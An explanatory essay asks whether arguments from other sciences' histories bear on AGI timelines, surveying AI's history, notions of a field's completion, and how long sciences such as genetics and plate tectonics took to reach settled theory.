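# Is AI research unusually fast, and how long do scientific fields take to reach completion?

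## What is being compared, and why

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Many of these researchers have wanted to build general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Experts disagree by decades about how near that is. One way to estimate this is to look at how long other research fields took to reach their goals.

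Some people infer that general AI is far off, because AI is about 70 years old and comparable fields took a century to reach completion. Others reply that AI moves faster than any earlier field, so those fields' timelines do not apply.

Here, a field is a body of researchers who work on a shared set of problems and have their own training, journals or conferences. Genetics was not yet a field when Gregor Mendel bred peas, so its age depends on whether one counts from his experiments or from when the field formed. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new case in order to predict it, and a base rate is how often, or how soon, some outcome occurred in that class. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which fields belong in the reference class, a choice that can change the base rate even when the facts about each field stay the same. Suppose a reference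 class holds 20 fields, of which 5 reached a settled theory within 70 years. The base rate for settling within 70 years is then 5 in 20, or 25%. If a critic excludes 10 of the fields that did not settle in that time, on the grounds that they have nothing in common with AI, the rate becomes 5 in 10, or 50%.

### The two arguments

Neither argument belongs to a single author, and people who use one of them usually leave some steps unstated. Written out, the slow argument runs:

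1. AI research began in 1956, so the field is about 70 years old.
2. Comparable fields needed about a century to finish what they set out to do.
3. AI will need about as long as those fields did.
4. General AI will arrive only when the field of AI has finished.

*Conclusion:* general AI is still decades away.

The fast argument runs:

1. AI research moves faster than research in any earlier field.
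2. The faster a field moves, the fewer years it needs to finish.
3. No earlier field moved fast enough to show how few years AI might need.

*Conclusion:* the time that earlier fields took sets no lower limit on the time to general AI.

The two arguments conflict only over the slow argument's assumption that AI will take about as long as the other fields did. Both also have a weakness, because "finish" can mean several things and they need it to mean the same thing for AI as for, say, genetics.

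Taken at face value, the slow argument also implies an earlier date than its users tend to suggest. A century from 1956 ends in 2056, 30 years away, and if a century is only the typical duration, some fields took much less. The fast argument has a different gap. The time a problem takes is *D*/*v*, where *D* is the amount of work it requires and *v* is the rate at which the field does that work, and evidence that AI moves quickly is evidence only about *v*. If AI researchers work three times as fast as geneticists did on a problem three times as large, they will take just as long. So even a sound version of the fast argument gives no reason to expect a short wait, though it does remove a reason to expect a long one.

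Both lines of thought are old. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, made a set of ten-year predictions based partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing" (reproduced in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a later mailing-list post). They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took nearly forty years.

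On the other side, Michael Shermer, introducing Kassan (2006), *A.I. Gone Awry*, in the newsletter of *Skeptic* magazine, observed that computer scientists had promised human-level AI for decades and that it now looked distant. His argument rests on AI's own missed dates, not on how long other sciences have taken, though people often confuse the two. The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closer to the slow argument in *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that "we have hardly even gotten started" and that most of the necessary work lies ahead.

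### A short history of the field

The 70-year count starts from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organised it, and their funding proposal, written in August 1955, introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They planned to work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, as quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of McCarthy (2024).

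McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that the Rockefeller Foundation gave the workshop half the money the organisers had asked for, and that the participants came at different times and kept to their own research. He had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI and did not get one. In his view, the workshop mainly produced the idea of AI as a branch of science, which was enough to set many people to work.

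*In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, an essay on the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, gives a good reason to look outside the field. It describes capable people asking the right questions, with plausible plans for answering them, where its author had expected naive boasting. It concludes that a rational reader in 1955 would have judged AI to be probably imminent. If a careful reading of the experts' own plans could be so misleading, it makes sense to check such plans against how long other difficult research took.

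Optimism about the field has since risen and fallen with its funding. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British Science Research Council and concluded that its results had fallen well short of its promises. *AI: Winter of Our Discontent* (Gabriel, 2024) places his report within the first "AI winter", a period of dwindling funding and interest. The next boom centred on expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) describes an early example, MYCIN, from 1974, which diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, provided that its users kept to its limits. The program represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals or death. Many later expert systems disappointed their buyers, and a second winter began in the late 1980s.

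The current period dates from 2012, when deep learning began to overtake other methods. In deep learning, programmers build a large network of simple computing units in many layers, and an automatic process adjusts the connections between them until the network gives good answers on a mass of examples. The programmers do not write down what the machine should know. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are such networks trained on very large bodies of text. The company Dejan AI, in a comparison of the 1955 proposal with the systems of 2026, notes that current models converse, write code and have reached gold-medal-level scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in structured tests. It adds that nobody has written down the networks' internal representations as the "precise description" the workshop's organisers had in mind.

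AI's starting date is open to argument. McCarthy thought that Alan Turing, who lectured on intelligent machines in 1947, may have been the first researcher in the field, which would make it nearly 80 years old. Starting in 2012 would make it 14, but would leave out decades of effort on the approach that succeeded. A defender of the fast argument might still prefer 2012, on the ground that deep learning is in effect a new field. This has some merit, because the methods that now dominate are far from those Newell had in view in 1983, when he could still say that AI had kept to a single paradigm, or at most two. But neural networks are as old as the rest of AI. Minsky built a small learning machine out of one in 1950, and McCarthy dated the split between researchers who imitated the nervous system and those who did not to 1956 or earlier. The researchers of 2012 revived one of the field's oldest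 lines of work, with far more data and computing power.

### A science, an engineering effort and a single goal

Which fields are comparable to AI depends on what kind of undertaking AI is. McCarthy's 2007 definition, "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", covers both science and engineering. In his written answers for an interview, *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), he had treated the two separately. AI as a science, he wrote, studies methods for achieving goals in complicated situations where information is partial, and those methods are often the same for people and machines. AI as a technology applies what is already known about intelligence to make useful programs. Lighthill had also put engineering work in a separate category.

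AI research has both a scientific goal, to explain intelligence, and an engineering goal, to build a machine that works, and each calls for different comparisons. In *The next 50 years*, Patrick Winston, who worked on programs that understand stories, hoped for a computational theory of human intelligence within half a century. Someone could develop such a theory without building a general AI. The natural comparisons for the scientific goal are other sciences that looked for a theory, such as genetics. For the engineering goal, they are inventions such as the steam engine, which pumped water out of mines for about a century before physicists had a theory of heat engines.

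The pursuit of general AI is different again because it has one target fixed in advance. In slides from a talk, McCarthy (2004) said that all the early workers in AI aimed for human level, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims began only in the 1970s. He doubted that much of the industrial work would lead to the original goal. A project with a single target is more like trying to prove a famous mathematical conjecture than like a whole science. Many people may try for a long time with little to show for it before somebody succeeds.

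The slow argument's figure of a century comes from fields whose researchers were looking for a theory, but its conclusion is about when a machine will arrive. That inference holds only if researchers must understand intelligence before they can build it. McCarthy spent his career trying to build intelligent machines by understanding intelligence, using mathematical logic to represent what a program knows, and he thought this the more promising approach. Yet he conceded in his 2004 slides that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without that understanding. In the same slides he asked whether bigger neural networks would be enough, and answered no. Deep learning has since made the concession look more important than he probably intended, because its practitioners have built very capable systems that they cannot explain in anything like the detail he wanted.

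### McCarthy's comparisons

McCarthy was also among the first to compare AI with other sciences in writing. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum whose file is dated May 1973, he sought to describe the state of the science separately from who should pay for it, and warned that any funding policy that ignored that state would disappoint. He wrote that progress in the theory of AI had been "disappointingly slow", but no worse than in other slow fields, such as genetics before the discovery of the structure of DNA, embryology, and the high energy physics of the day.

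His claim was about theory. In the memorandum, McCarthy was both more pessimistic and more hopeful about building things. He thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a given date. He compared the difficulty to that of using the mechanisms of DNA to make an artificial animal that has specified properties and breeds true. He thought human-level computer vision was also out of reach of a development programme, but that vision good enough for industry, the military and perhaps cars was probably within reach. He gave no single answer for how far along AI was, because it depended on the aim.

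He thought theory was slow mainly because mistaken ideas about method kept people from the right problems, and he wanted researchers to work out what a program needs to know before working out how it should search for solutions. If he was right, the delay was partly avoidable, and the years already spent are a poor guide to how many remain. An April 1975 revision of the memorandum mentions considerable success in implementing the mechanisms that researchers did understand, but it doesn't change the comparison with the three sciences.

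McCarthy's comparison is weak evidence for the slow argument because he chose his cases for being slow. He was answering the complaint that AI had stalled, so he only needed to show that respectable sciences had stalled too. Estimating a base rate would require including fast fields as well. One of his three fields, particle physics, also did not stay slow for long. Within a few years, physicists had settled on the core of the Standard Model, the account of elementary particles and forces that they still use.

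The figure of a century appears in McCarthy's 1987 interview answers. He wrote that when people asked him how long it would be before programs had human-level intelligence, he could only say between 5 and 500 years, and he added, "It was 100 years from Mendel to the genetic code." His slides gave the same range 17 years later, in 2004. In 2007 he explained that most AI researchers believed the problem needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody can say when those will come. He was using genetics to show that a hard problem can take a very long time even when nothing has gone wrong, and his range allowed for general AI within five years as well as for a wait far longer than a century. The slow argument instead treats the century as an estimate of how long AI will take.

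The hundred years from Mendel to the genetic code is only a rough illustration, because genetics hardly existed as a field for about a third of that time. Mendel published in 1866, but other biologists took up his results only in 1900. From then, geneticists took under 70 years to work out the code, which is less time than researchers have already spent on AI.

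## What it means for a field to be complete

By 1966 biologists had worked out what each of the 64 three-letter "words", or codons, in the genetic code stands for. Genetics as a whole was still unfinished. Nobody had yet read a whole genome, and geneticists still cannot predict most traits from one. McCarthy counted a hundred years from Mendel to the code, but he would have got a different number if he had chosen a different endpoint.

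People who describe a field as complete usually mean that it has met one of five finishing conditions:

1. *Closed theory.* The field has a theory that no small change could improve, and that stays valid wherever its concepts apply.
2. *Maturity.* Researchers in the field share a framework, so they agree on which problems matter and on what would count as solving them.
3. *Exhausted catalogue.* Researchers have found every item of a stated kind, and have a good reason to think that no others exist.
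4. *Solved problem.* Somebody has met a criterion of success that people in the field had laid down beforehand.
5. *Working artefact.* Somebody has built a device or program that does what its builders wanted, whether or not anyone can explain why it works.

Some of these are easier to lose than others. Researchers can abandon a shared framework, but a correct proof stays correct, and a working machine keeps working after someone refutes the theory behind it.

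A closed theory is also more than a settled one. A theory is settled when researchers no longer dispute its account of their field's central phenomena within a stated domain. Geologists largely stopped disputing plate tectonics around 1970, but they have made small improvements to it ever since, so it is settled but not closed. Historians can tell when a theory became settled much more easily than when it became closed, because they can see when the arguments stopped.

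### Closed theories and mature fields

Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, introduced the idea of a closed theory to describe what Newtonian mechanics had become. In a closed theory, the concepts depend on one another so tightly that nobody can change one and keep the rest. Heisenberg concluded that however far science advances, the theory's laws will hold for anything people can describe with those concepts. He thought physicists had only a few such theories, including Newton's mechanics and quantum mechanics.

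Relativity looks like a counterexample, since physicists often describe it as correcting Newton. In Newtonian mechanics a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has momentum *mv*. In special relativity its momentum is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. For the Earth, which travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, the two values differ by about 5 parts in a billion. For a particle at 90% of the speed of light, the relativistic value is more than twice the Newtonian one.

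Heisenberg argued that the square root belongs to a different set of concepts from Newton's and is not a correction that Newton missed. In Newton's mechanics, all observers agree on whether two events happen at the same time, but in relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree. Nobody could get that result by slightly adjusting Newton's equations, because it requires a new concept of time. On this view, physicists learned from relativity where Newton's concepts stop applying, but they kept his laws unchanged within that limit, where engineers still use them to design bridges.

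The planet Mercury provides some evidence for this. Astronomers had known since the late 1850s that Newton's law of gravitation did not quite account for Mercury's motion. *A Sense of Crisis* (Kragh, 2012), a history of physics around 1900, describes several unsuccessful attempts to improve the law or give it a new foundation. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This fitted Mercury but later turned out not to fit the Moon. Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 with general relativity, in which gravity is not a force. So small changes did fail, as Heisenberg's account implies. His claim that the theory stays valid wherever its concepts apply is harder to test, because any astronomer in 1850 would have said that Newton's concepts applied to Mercury.

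Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum mechanics, rejected this idea. *Open or Closed?* (Bokulich 2004) traces his long debate with Heisenberg, who thought classical and quantum theories were closed. Dirac thought they were open, and regarded even the best theories as approximations that physicists should expect to revise. If he was right, no science has ever met the first finishing condition, so the base rate for meeting it would be zero.

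The second condition comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, an immature field consists of competing schools that each have to argue for their own foundations, as in the study of light before Newton. A field matures when its members come to share a paradigm, a model achievement that shows them how to pose and solve problems. They can then take the foundations for granted and do what Kuhn called normal science, which he compared to solving puzzles. In a 1969 postscript, he allowed that the early schools have paradigms too, and that a field matures when it gets the first one able to support this kind of puzzle-solving.

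Maturity therefore arrives near the start of a field's most productive work. It can also end, because in Kuhn's account anomalies pile up, researchers lose confidence in the framework, and a revolution replaces it. *Heisenberg Meets Kuhn* (2022) draws on a conversation the two had in 1963, just after Heisenberg had read Kuhn's book. It finds they agreed that theories stand or fall as wholes, that one replaces another by revolution, and that the concepts of successive theories do not fully translate into each other. But Heisenberg thought that a closed theory was final within its domain, while Kuhn made no such claim for paradigms, so in his account a mature field may have to start again on new foundations.

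### The finalization thesis

In the 1970s, three German researchers, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, built a theory of science policy on Heisenberg's idea. They named it "finalization", from the Latin *finis*, which means both an end and a purpose. *Finalization in Science* (Schäfer, 1983), a volume of the group's essays, gives the central claim that modern science converges over time on a number of closed theories, which only major changes could improve.

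They divided a field's development into three phases. In the exploratory phase, researchers have no theory strong enough to organise their work, so they study whatever seems interesting or useful. Outside goals can influence the research, though more or less by chance. Chemistry before Lavoisier was in this phase, as was genetics before the double helix, and the group placed the cancer research of their own day there too. In the second phase, researchers are building the central theory. The theory largely determines which problem comes next, and outsiders who try to steer the work will mostly get in the way. In the third phase, the theory is closed. There is no longer an obvious next problem, but researchers can extend the theory in many directions, and society can reasonably choose among them. In fluid mechanics, for example, the basic equations date from the nineteenth century, and much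 of the later research concerned things people wanted to build, such as aircraft and engines.

Closed theories were only part of the group's explanation. Böhme and his colleagues gave three causes for the weakening of science's internal direction. The first was "theoretical maturity" in basic disciplines such as physics and chemistry. The second was that some sciences, including psychology, had partly stopped demanding causal explanations and turned to functional ones. The third was the need to combine ecological approaches with the older analytical methods.

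The thesis set off an often bitter argument in Germany that lasted from 1976 to 1982. Some academics objected on political grounds, because they saw a threat to the freedom of research. The philosophical objection was that the group had never shown that any theory is complete in an interesting sense. If a complete theory must never fail anywhere, then Newtonian mechanics is not complete, because it fails for Mercury's orbit. But if a theory only has to hold where it holds, then every theory is complete, even a bad one. The thesis needs a definition between these two, and nobody had clearly stated one.

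Böhme defended the idea in a 1980 paper, *On the Possibility of Closed Theories*. Any successful defence has to define a theory's domain without appealing to the theory's own success. One way is to choose a range of speeds, masses and distances and a level of precision in advance, then measure whether Newtonian mechanics ever fails within them. In 1992 the philosopher Ian Hacking offered a related explanation of why such theories last. He argued that researchers in a mature laboratory science have adjusted their theories, instruments and methods of analysis to one another, so the theory stays true of the phenomena those instruments produce.

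Specifying a range and a precision saves the idea of completion by making it a claim that somebody can check, but it also makes the claim modest. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is complete for designing bridges. The group wanted a stronger claim because they meant to identify whole disciplines that were ready for outside direction, and their critics were still unpersuaded in 1982. A weaker version of the thesis does seem right, though. When researchers have a reliable theory, they apply it, and the field may well grow.

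### Fields that are complete in one sense only

The five conditions are easiest to tell apart in cases where a field meets one and fails another.

| Case | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic table | Exhausted catalogue, up to uranium | Exhausted catalogue of all possible elements |
| Gross anatomy | Maturity | Closed theory |
| Finite simple groups | Solved problem and exhausted catalogue | Closed theory of why the exceptions exist |
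| Checkers | Solved problem, from the opening position | Solved problem, from every position |
| Protein structure prediction | Working artefact | Closed theory of how proteins fold |

When Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, he left gaps for undiscovered elements, and chemists soon filled several of them. But he could not be sure he had left enough. In the 1890s chemists discovered argon and its relatives, an entire column that the table had no room for. Chemists could properly test whether the table was complete only after 1913, when Henry Moseley used X-rays to show that each element has a whole number, now known to be the number of protons in its nucleus. They could then count the gaps. Seven elements lighter than uranium were missing, and researchers had found them all by 1945. Physicists have since made heavier elements, up to number 118, and laboratories have been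 trying to make the next two. The table is complete up to uranium, but nobody knows how many heavier elements are possible.

Gross anatomy, the study of body parts visible to the naked eye, has no equivalent of Moseley's numbers. Anatomists have dissected human bodies systematically for nearly five centuries and agree on almost everything they see. Yet in 2020, Dutch cancer specialists looking at medical scans reported a pair of salivary glands behind the nose. Some anatomists doubted that the glands were new or should count as separate organs. Such small disputes will probably continue, because the catalogue depends partly on what anatomists agree to treat as one item. The field also has nothing like a closed theory, and it leaves the question of why the body has these parts to embryologists and evolutionary biologists.

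Mathematicians can do better, because they can prove that a list is complete. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred people contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but it had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. The classification theorem satisfies the third and fourth conditions, but many group theorists still want a shorter proof and an explanation of why the 26 exceptions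 exist.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers (draughts), proving that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but they did not have to examine most of them. They computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces by working backwards, and searched forwards from the opening for enough lines of play to connect it to those endings. Game theorists call this a weak solution because it gives perfect play only from the start of the game. A strong solution would give perfect play from every position that could arise. Schaeffer's program Chinook had become world champion in 1994, 13 years before even the weak solution. Neither the program nor the proof required a theory of checkers that a person could learn.

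The AlphaFold dispute is the most instructive of the five because biologists disagreed about what the problem had been. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Since 1994 the organisation CASP has run a contest every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning program from DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that the problem was in some sense solved.

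Other biologists objected at once. The structural biologist Stephen Curry wrote that DeepMind had not solved protein folding. Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum had already explained in 2012 that "the protein-folding problem" was three problems: what physical forces make a sequence take its shape, how it folds so quickly, and whether a computer can predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold mainly addresses the third, and it had limits there too. When DeepMind applied the program to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it predicted the positions of only 58% of the amino acids with confidence. That figure understates the program's ability, since many of the remaining stretches have no fixed shape to predict.

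Both sides were largely right. AlphaFold met a criterion that the contest's organisers had set in advance, for single proteins of the sort they tested, and biologists use it every day. It did not provide a theory of folding, which the contest did not require. The organisers have continued the contest with harder targets, such as assemblies of several molecules. Both "2020" and "not yet" are therefore defensible answers to the question of when structural biology was finished.

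### Whether insiders can tell

Specialists are usually the best judges of whether their own field is finished when the goal is a solved problem or a working artefact, although Gorenstein's announcement was 21 years early. Closed theories are much harder to judge. Heisenberg himself held that physicists can discover the limits of such a theory only by experience.

Late nineteenth-century physics is the standard cautionary tale about declaring a field complete, but much of the evidence for the tale is misquotation. In the popular version, physicists thought they had only to measure a few more decimal places, and then relativity and quantum mechanics arrived. In *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, Montambaux (2026) goes back to the original texts and finds that Lord Kelvin, who is usually blamed, never said that physics had nothing new to discover. In April 1900, Kelvin lectured on two "clouds" over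 the physics of his day. The first was that experimenters had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that they thought carried light. The second concerned the heat that gases absorb. According to the theory of the time, each way in which a molecule can move or vibrate should add *R*/2 to the heat capacity of a gas, where *R* is a constant. A two-atom molecule has seven such ways, which gives 7*R*/2, but experimenters measured about 5*R*/2. The first cloud led to special relativity, and physicists needed quantum theory to remove the second.

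The case against Albert Michelson, who made the most famous of the failed ether measurements, is stronger. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, his July 1894 address at the University of Chicago, he said that physicists had probably established most of the "grand underlying principles", and that future progress would lie chiefly in applying them rigorously. He added that an eminent physicist had told people to look for the future truths of physics "in the sixth place of decimals". People who quote this tend to leave out his opening statement that it is never safe to say that physics has no more marvels in store.

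Montambaux reads the speech generously, as an argument that better instruments would lead to new discoveries. That fits the examples Michelson gave in his 1903 book, such as argon, which Lord Rayleigh had discovered because a given volume of nitrogen from the air weighed slightly more than it should. But in the same passage Michelson wrote that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting the fundamental laws was "exceedingly remote". Kragh adds that Michelson looked forward at about this time to a theory that would explain all of physics as motions of the ether, which Einstein made unnecessary in 1905. More precise measurement did lead to new discoveries, as Michelson expected, but physicists had to give up more of their existing theory than he thought.

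Philipp von Jolly's advice to Max Planck is a clearer example of a mistaken insider. According to Backreaction's *Advent calender #9* (2011), a physics blog post, Planck left school in 1874 unsure whether to study music, classics or physics, and went to see Jolly, a physicist at the University of Munich. As Planck remembered it, Jolly said that physics was almost fully mature now that the conservation of energy had been discovered. There might be a speck of dust or a bubble left to examine in some corner, but theoretical physics was approaching the perfection that geometry had had for centuries. In fact, mathematicians had already shown that Euclid's geometry was only one of several, and Einstein would later need one of the others. The better-known version of Jolly's remark, in which all that remains is to fill a few unimportant holes, is apparently a later paraphrase, according to Quote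 Investigator's *Quote Origin*. Even Planck's own account comes from a lecture in 1924, about fifty years after the conversation, so hindsight may have shaped it.

In *The Completeness of Nineteenth-Century Science* (1972), the historian Lawrence Badash found that Jolly's belief was real but mild among physicists, and compared it to a low-grade infection. Kragh, who cites him, concludes that some physicists did think their science essentially complete, but that this was "hardly the generally held view". In the 1890s physicists were arguing about whether atoms existed, whether energy was more fundamental than matter, and how the laws of mechanics, which work equally well backwards in time, could explain why heat flows only one way. Kragh notes that only a minority thought these disputes amounted to a serious crisis.

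The story is therefore a weaker warning about experts than its popularity suggests. It shows that a few eminent people misjudged how complete physics was, and that nobody, including Kelvin, foresaw what would replace it, but not that a whole profession wrongly declared its work finished.

### Horgan's "The End of Science"

The best-known modern claim of completion comes from the science journalist John Horgan, who argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the great age of discovery was over. In his view, scientists had already found the main outlines of reality, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, quantum mechanics, relativity and the Big Bang, and could not discover them again. He expected applied science to continue, along with plenty of detailed work within existing frameworks. But he thought that anyone who wanted to go beyond Darwin or Einstein would increasingly turn to speculation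 that no experiment can test, which he called ironic science. His main example from physics was string theory.

Many scientists replied that people had said the same in the 1890s. Horgan had anticipated this objection and answered that most physicists of that time had not thought so. The evidence from Badash and Kragh suggests he was mostly right. Even if he were wrong, one mistaken claim of this kind would not show that every later one is mistaken.

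John Maddox, a former editor of *Nature*, replied more directly in *What Remains to Be Discovered* (1998), a long survey of open questions, including the origin of life, how the brain works and how to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. Horgan did not deny that such questions were open, but he suspected that scientists would either answer them within existing frameworks or never answer them. This makes his thesis hard to refute, since he could count almost any outcome short of a revolution in its favour.

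The record since 1996 is mixed. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Hardly anyone had expected this, and physicists still cannot explain it, but they could describe it without replacing general relativity by restoring a constant that Einstein had once put into his equations. Horgan also won a public bet with the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would receive a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces by 2020. Neither result settles much, because thirty years without a revolution in fundamental physics is not unusual. Nearly two centuries passed between Newton's laws of motion and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

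The larger problem is that Horgan claimed the list of great discoveries was complete but had no argument for it. Richard Feynman had made a similar claim in lectures published in 1965, comparing finding the laws of nature to discovering America, which one can do only once. The comparison assumes what it is meant to show. Geographers knew the size of the Earth, so they could tell when they had found the last continent, but physicists have no such measure of how many laws there are. According to Quote Investigator, George Gamow used the same image for cosmology in 1958, writing that astronomers now had a fairly complete general picture of the universe and that larger telescopes would probably show them more of the same galaxies. Within seven years, astronomers had identified quasars and detected the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which Gamow's collaborators had predicted in 1948.

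## How long sciences took to reach settled theory

Settled theories are easier to date than closed ones, so the table below compares how long ten sciences took to reach a settled theory. The "Years" column counts from the start to the end that a general history would probably give. The last two columns show how far a reasonable person could shorten or lengthen that count by choosing different events.

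| Science | Start | End | Years | Short count | Long count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical mechanics | 1543, Copernicus's Sun-centred system | 1687, Newton's *Principia* | 144 | 49, from Galileo on falling bodies (1638) | 216, to the predicted return of Halley's comet (1759) |
| Atomic theory of matter | 1808, Dalton's atoms | 1908, Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion | 100 | 52, to the Karlsruhe congress on atomic weights (1860) | 170, from Bernoulli's theory of gases (1738) |
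| Electromagnetism | 1820, Ørsted deflects a compass with a current | 1865, Maxwell's field theory | 45 | 34, from Faraday's discovery of induction (1831) | 103, from Coulomb's law (1785) to Hertz's radio waves (1888) |
| Thermodynamics | 1824, Carnot on heat engines | 1850, Clausius's two laws | 26 | 7, from Joule's first measurements (1843) | 82, to Nernst's heat theorem (1906) |
| Germ theory of disease | 1857, Pasteur on fermentation | 1882, Koch finds the tuberculosis bacterium | 25 | 6, from Koch on anthrax (1876) | 336, from Fracastoro's "seeds" of disease (1546) |
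| Evolution | 1859, Darwin's *Origin of Species* | 1942, Huxley's *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* | 83 | 24, from Fisher's Mendelian account of continuous traits (1918) | 133, from Lamarck (1809) |
| Genetics | 1900, biologists take up Mendel's results | 1953, the double helix | 53 | 15, to the chromosome theory (1915) | 100, from Mendel's paper (1866) to the genetic code (1966) |
| Quantum mechanics | 1900, Planck's quantum | 1927, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle | 27 | 13, from Bohr's atom (1913) to Schrödinger's equation (1926) | 73, from Kirchhoff's black-body problem (1859) to von Neumann's textbook (1932) |
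| Conventional superconductivity | 1911, Kamerlingh Onnes's discovery | 1957, the BCS theory | 46 | 24, from the Meissner effect (1933) | 50, to direct evidence of electron pairs (1961) |
| Plate tectonics | 1912, Wegener's continental drift | 1968, the theory of rigid plates | 56 | 6, from Hess on the spreading sea floor (1962) | 110, from Snider-Pellegrini's map of joined continents (1858) |

With the usual start and end dates, the ten sciences took a median of 49.5 years to reach settled theory. Seven took less than 60 years, and only two took a century or more. The median falls to 19.5 years with the latest start and earliest end for each science, and rises to 106.5 with the earliest start and latest end. The slow argument's premise that comparable fields needed about a century therefore holds for these ten only if one consistently uses the earliest start and latest end.

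Most of the usual end dates are also somewhat early, because they mark the publication of a theory rather than the end of the argument over it. Huygens and Leibniz rejected Newton's gravity, which acted across empty space with no mechanism. Many French natural philosophers preferred Descartes's whirlpools of matter until expeditions in the 1730s found that the Earth is flattened at the poles, as Newton had predicted. Maxwell's theory had few followers outside Britain before Hertz produced the waves it predicted.

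Choosing an end date also means deciding how many dissenters to allow. *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Boaz Miller's review of the philosophical literature, contrasts two standards. Aviezer Tucker accepts a consensus only when no expert dissents. Miller thinks this is too strict for a large community, where somebody will probably always disagree, so he looks at whether institutions have adopted the view and its opponents have become marginal. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys rejected moving continents until his death in 1989, so by Tucker's standard plate tectonics took at least 77 years. Miller also thinks researchers can have a consensus while disagreeing about metaphysics, as long as they share a formalism and standards of evidence. Quantum mechanics counts as settled only with this allowance, because physicists still argue about what the theory implies about reality.

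*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* suggests more practical signs that a field has accepted a claim as fact. Researchers take it for granted in new papers, journal editors lose interest in experiments that merely confirm it, and textbooks stop presenting alternatives. A false claim can meet all three conditions, so these signs show only when a field reached agreement.

### What researchers had settled in three cases

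Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and then drifted apart. He had evidence from matching coastlines, rocks and fossils, and the South African geologist Alex du Toit published much more evidence in 1937. According to Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory*, geologists still did not generally accept the idea, because they lacked detailed evidence and knew of no force that could move a continent through solid rock. American geologists were the most hostile, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, because few of them worked on the southern hemisphere, where drift solved the most puzzles.

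The first strong new evidence for continental drift convinced few geologists. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field and so record the direction of the pole. In the 1950s the geophysicist Keith Runcorn compared rocks from Europe and North America and found that the pole positions they recorded consistently differed, but would match if the two continents had once been together. This converted him to drift. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* gives two historians' explanations of why most geologists remained unconvinced. Ursula Marvin thinks most of them knew too little about rock magnetism to appreciate the result, while Homer LeGrand thinks they were waiting for the specialists, who disagreed among themselves.

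The decisive evidence for continental drift came from the sea floor. In 1962 Harry Hess proposed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, this crust should carry stripes of alternating magnetism that match on the two sides of a ridge. By 1966 ships had recorded such stripes in the Pacific. In April 1967 geologists were still split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof, according to a report reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*.

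The theory came within a year or so of that report. A rigid plate on a sphere can move only by rotating about an axis through the sphere's centre. The speed at any point on its edge is therefore *ωR* sin *θ*, where *ω* is the rate of rotation, *R* is the Earth's radius and *θ* is the angle between that point and the axis. This means one axis and one rate determine the speed of spreading along a whole ridge. In 1968 Jason Morgan showed that measurements from the Atlantic fitted this pattern. Drilling ships, which began work the same year, found that the sea floor gets older with distance from the ridge. Within a few years introductory textbooks were teaching plate tectonics as the framework for all of geology.

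Geologists had agreed that the plates move and how they move, but not on what drives them. Macmillan's *The Theory of Plate Tectonics and the Scientific Method*, a textbook chapter, describes competing hypotheses about how currents in the Earth's mantle move the plates, although geologists treat the theory as fact. The lack of a known driving force had been the main objection to Wegener, and geologists accepted his conclusion without fully answering that objection. If the field's goal had been to explain what drives the plates, the field would still be unfinished after 114 years.

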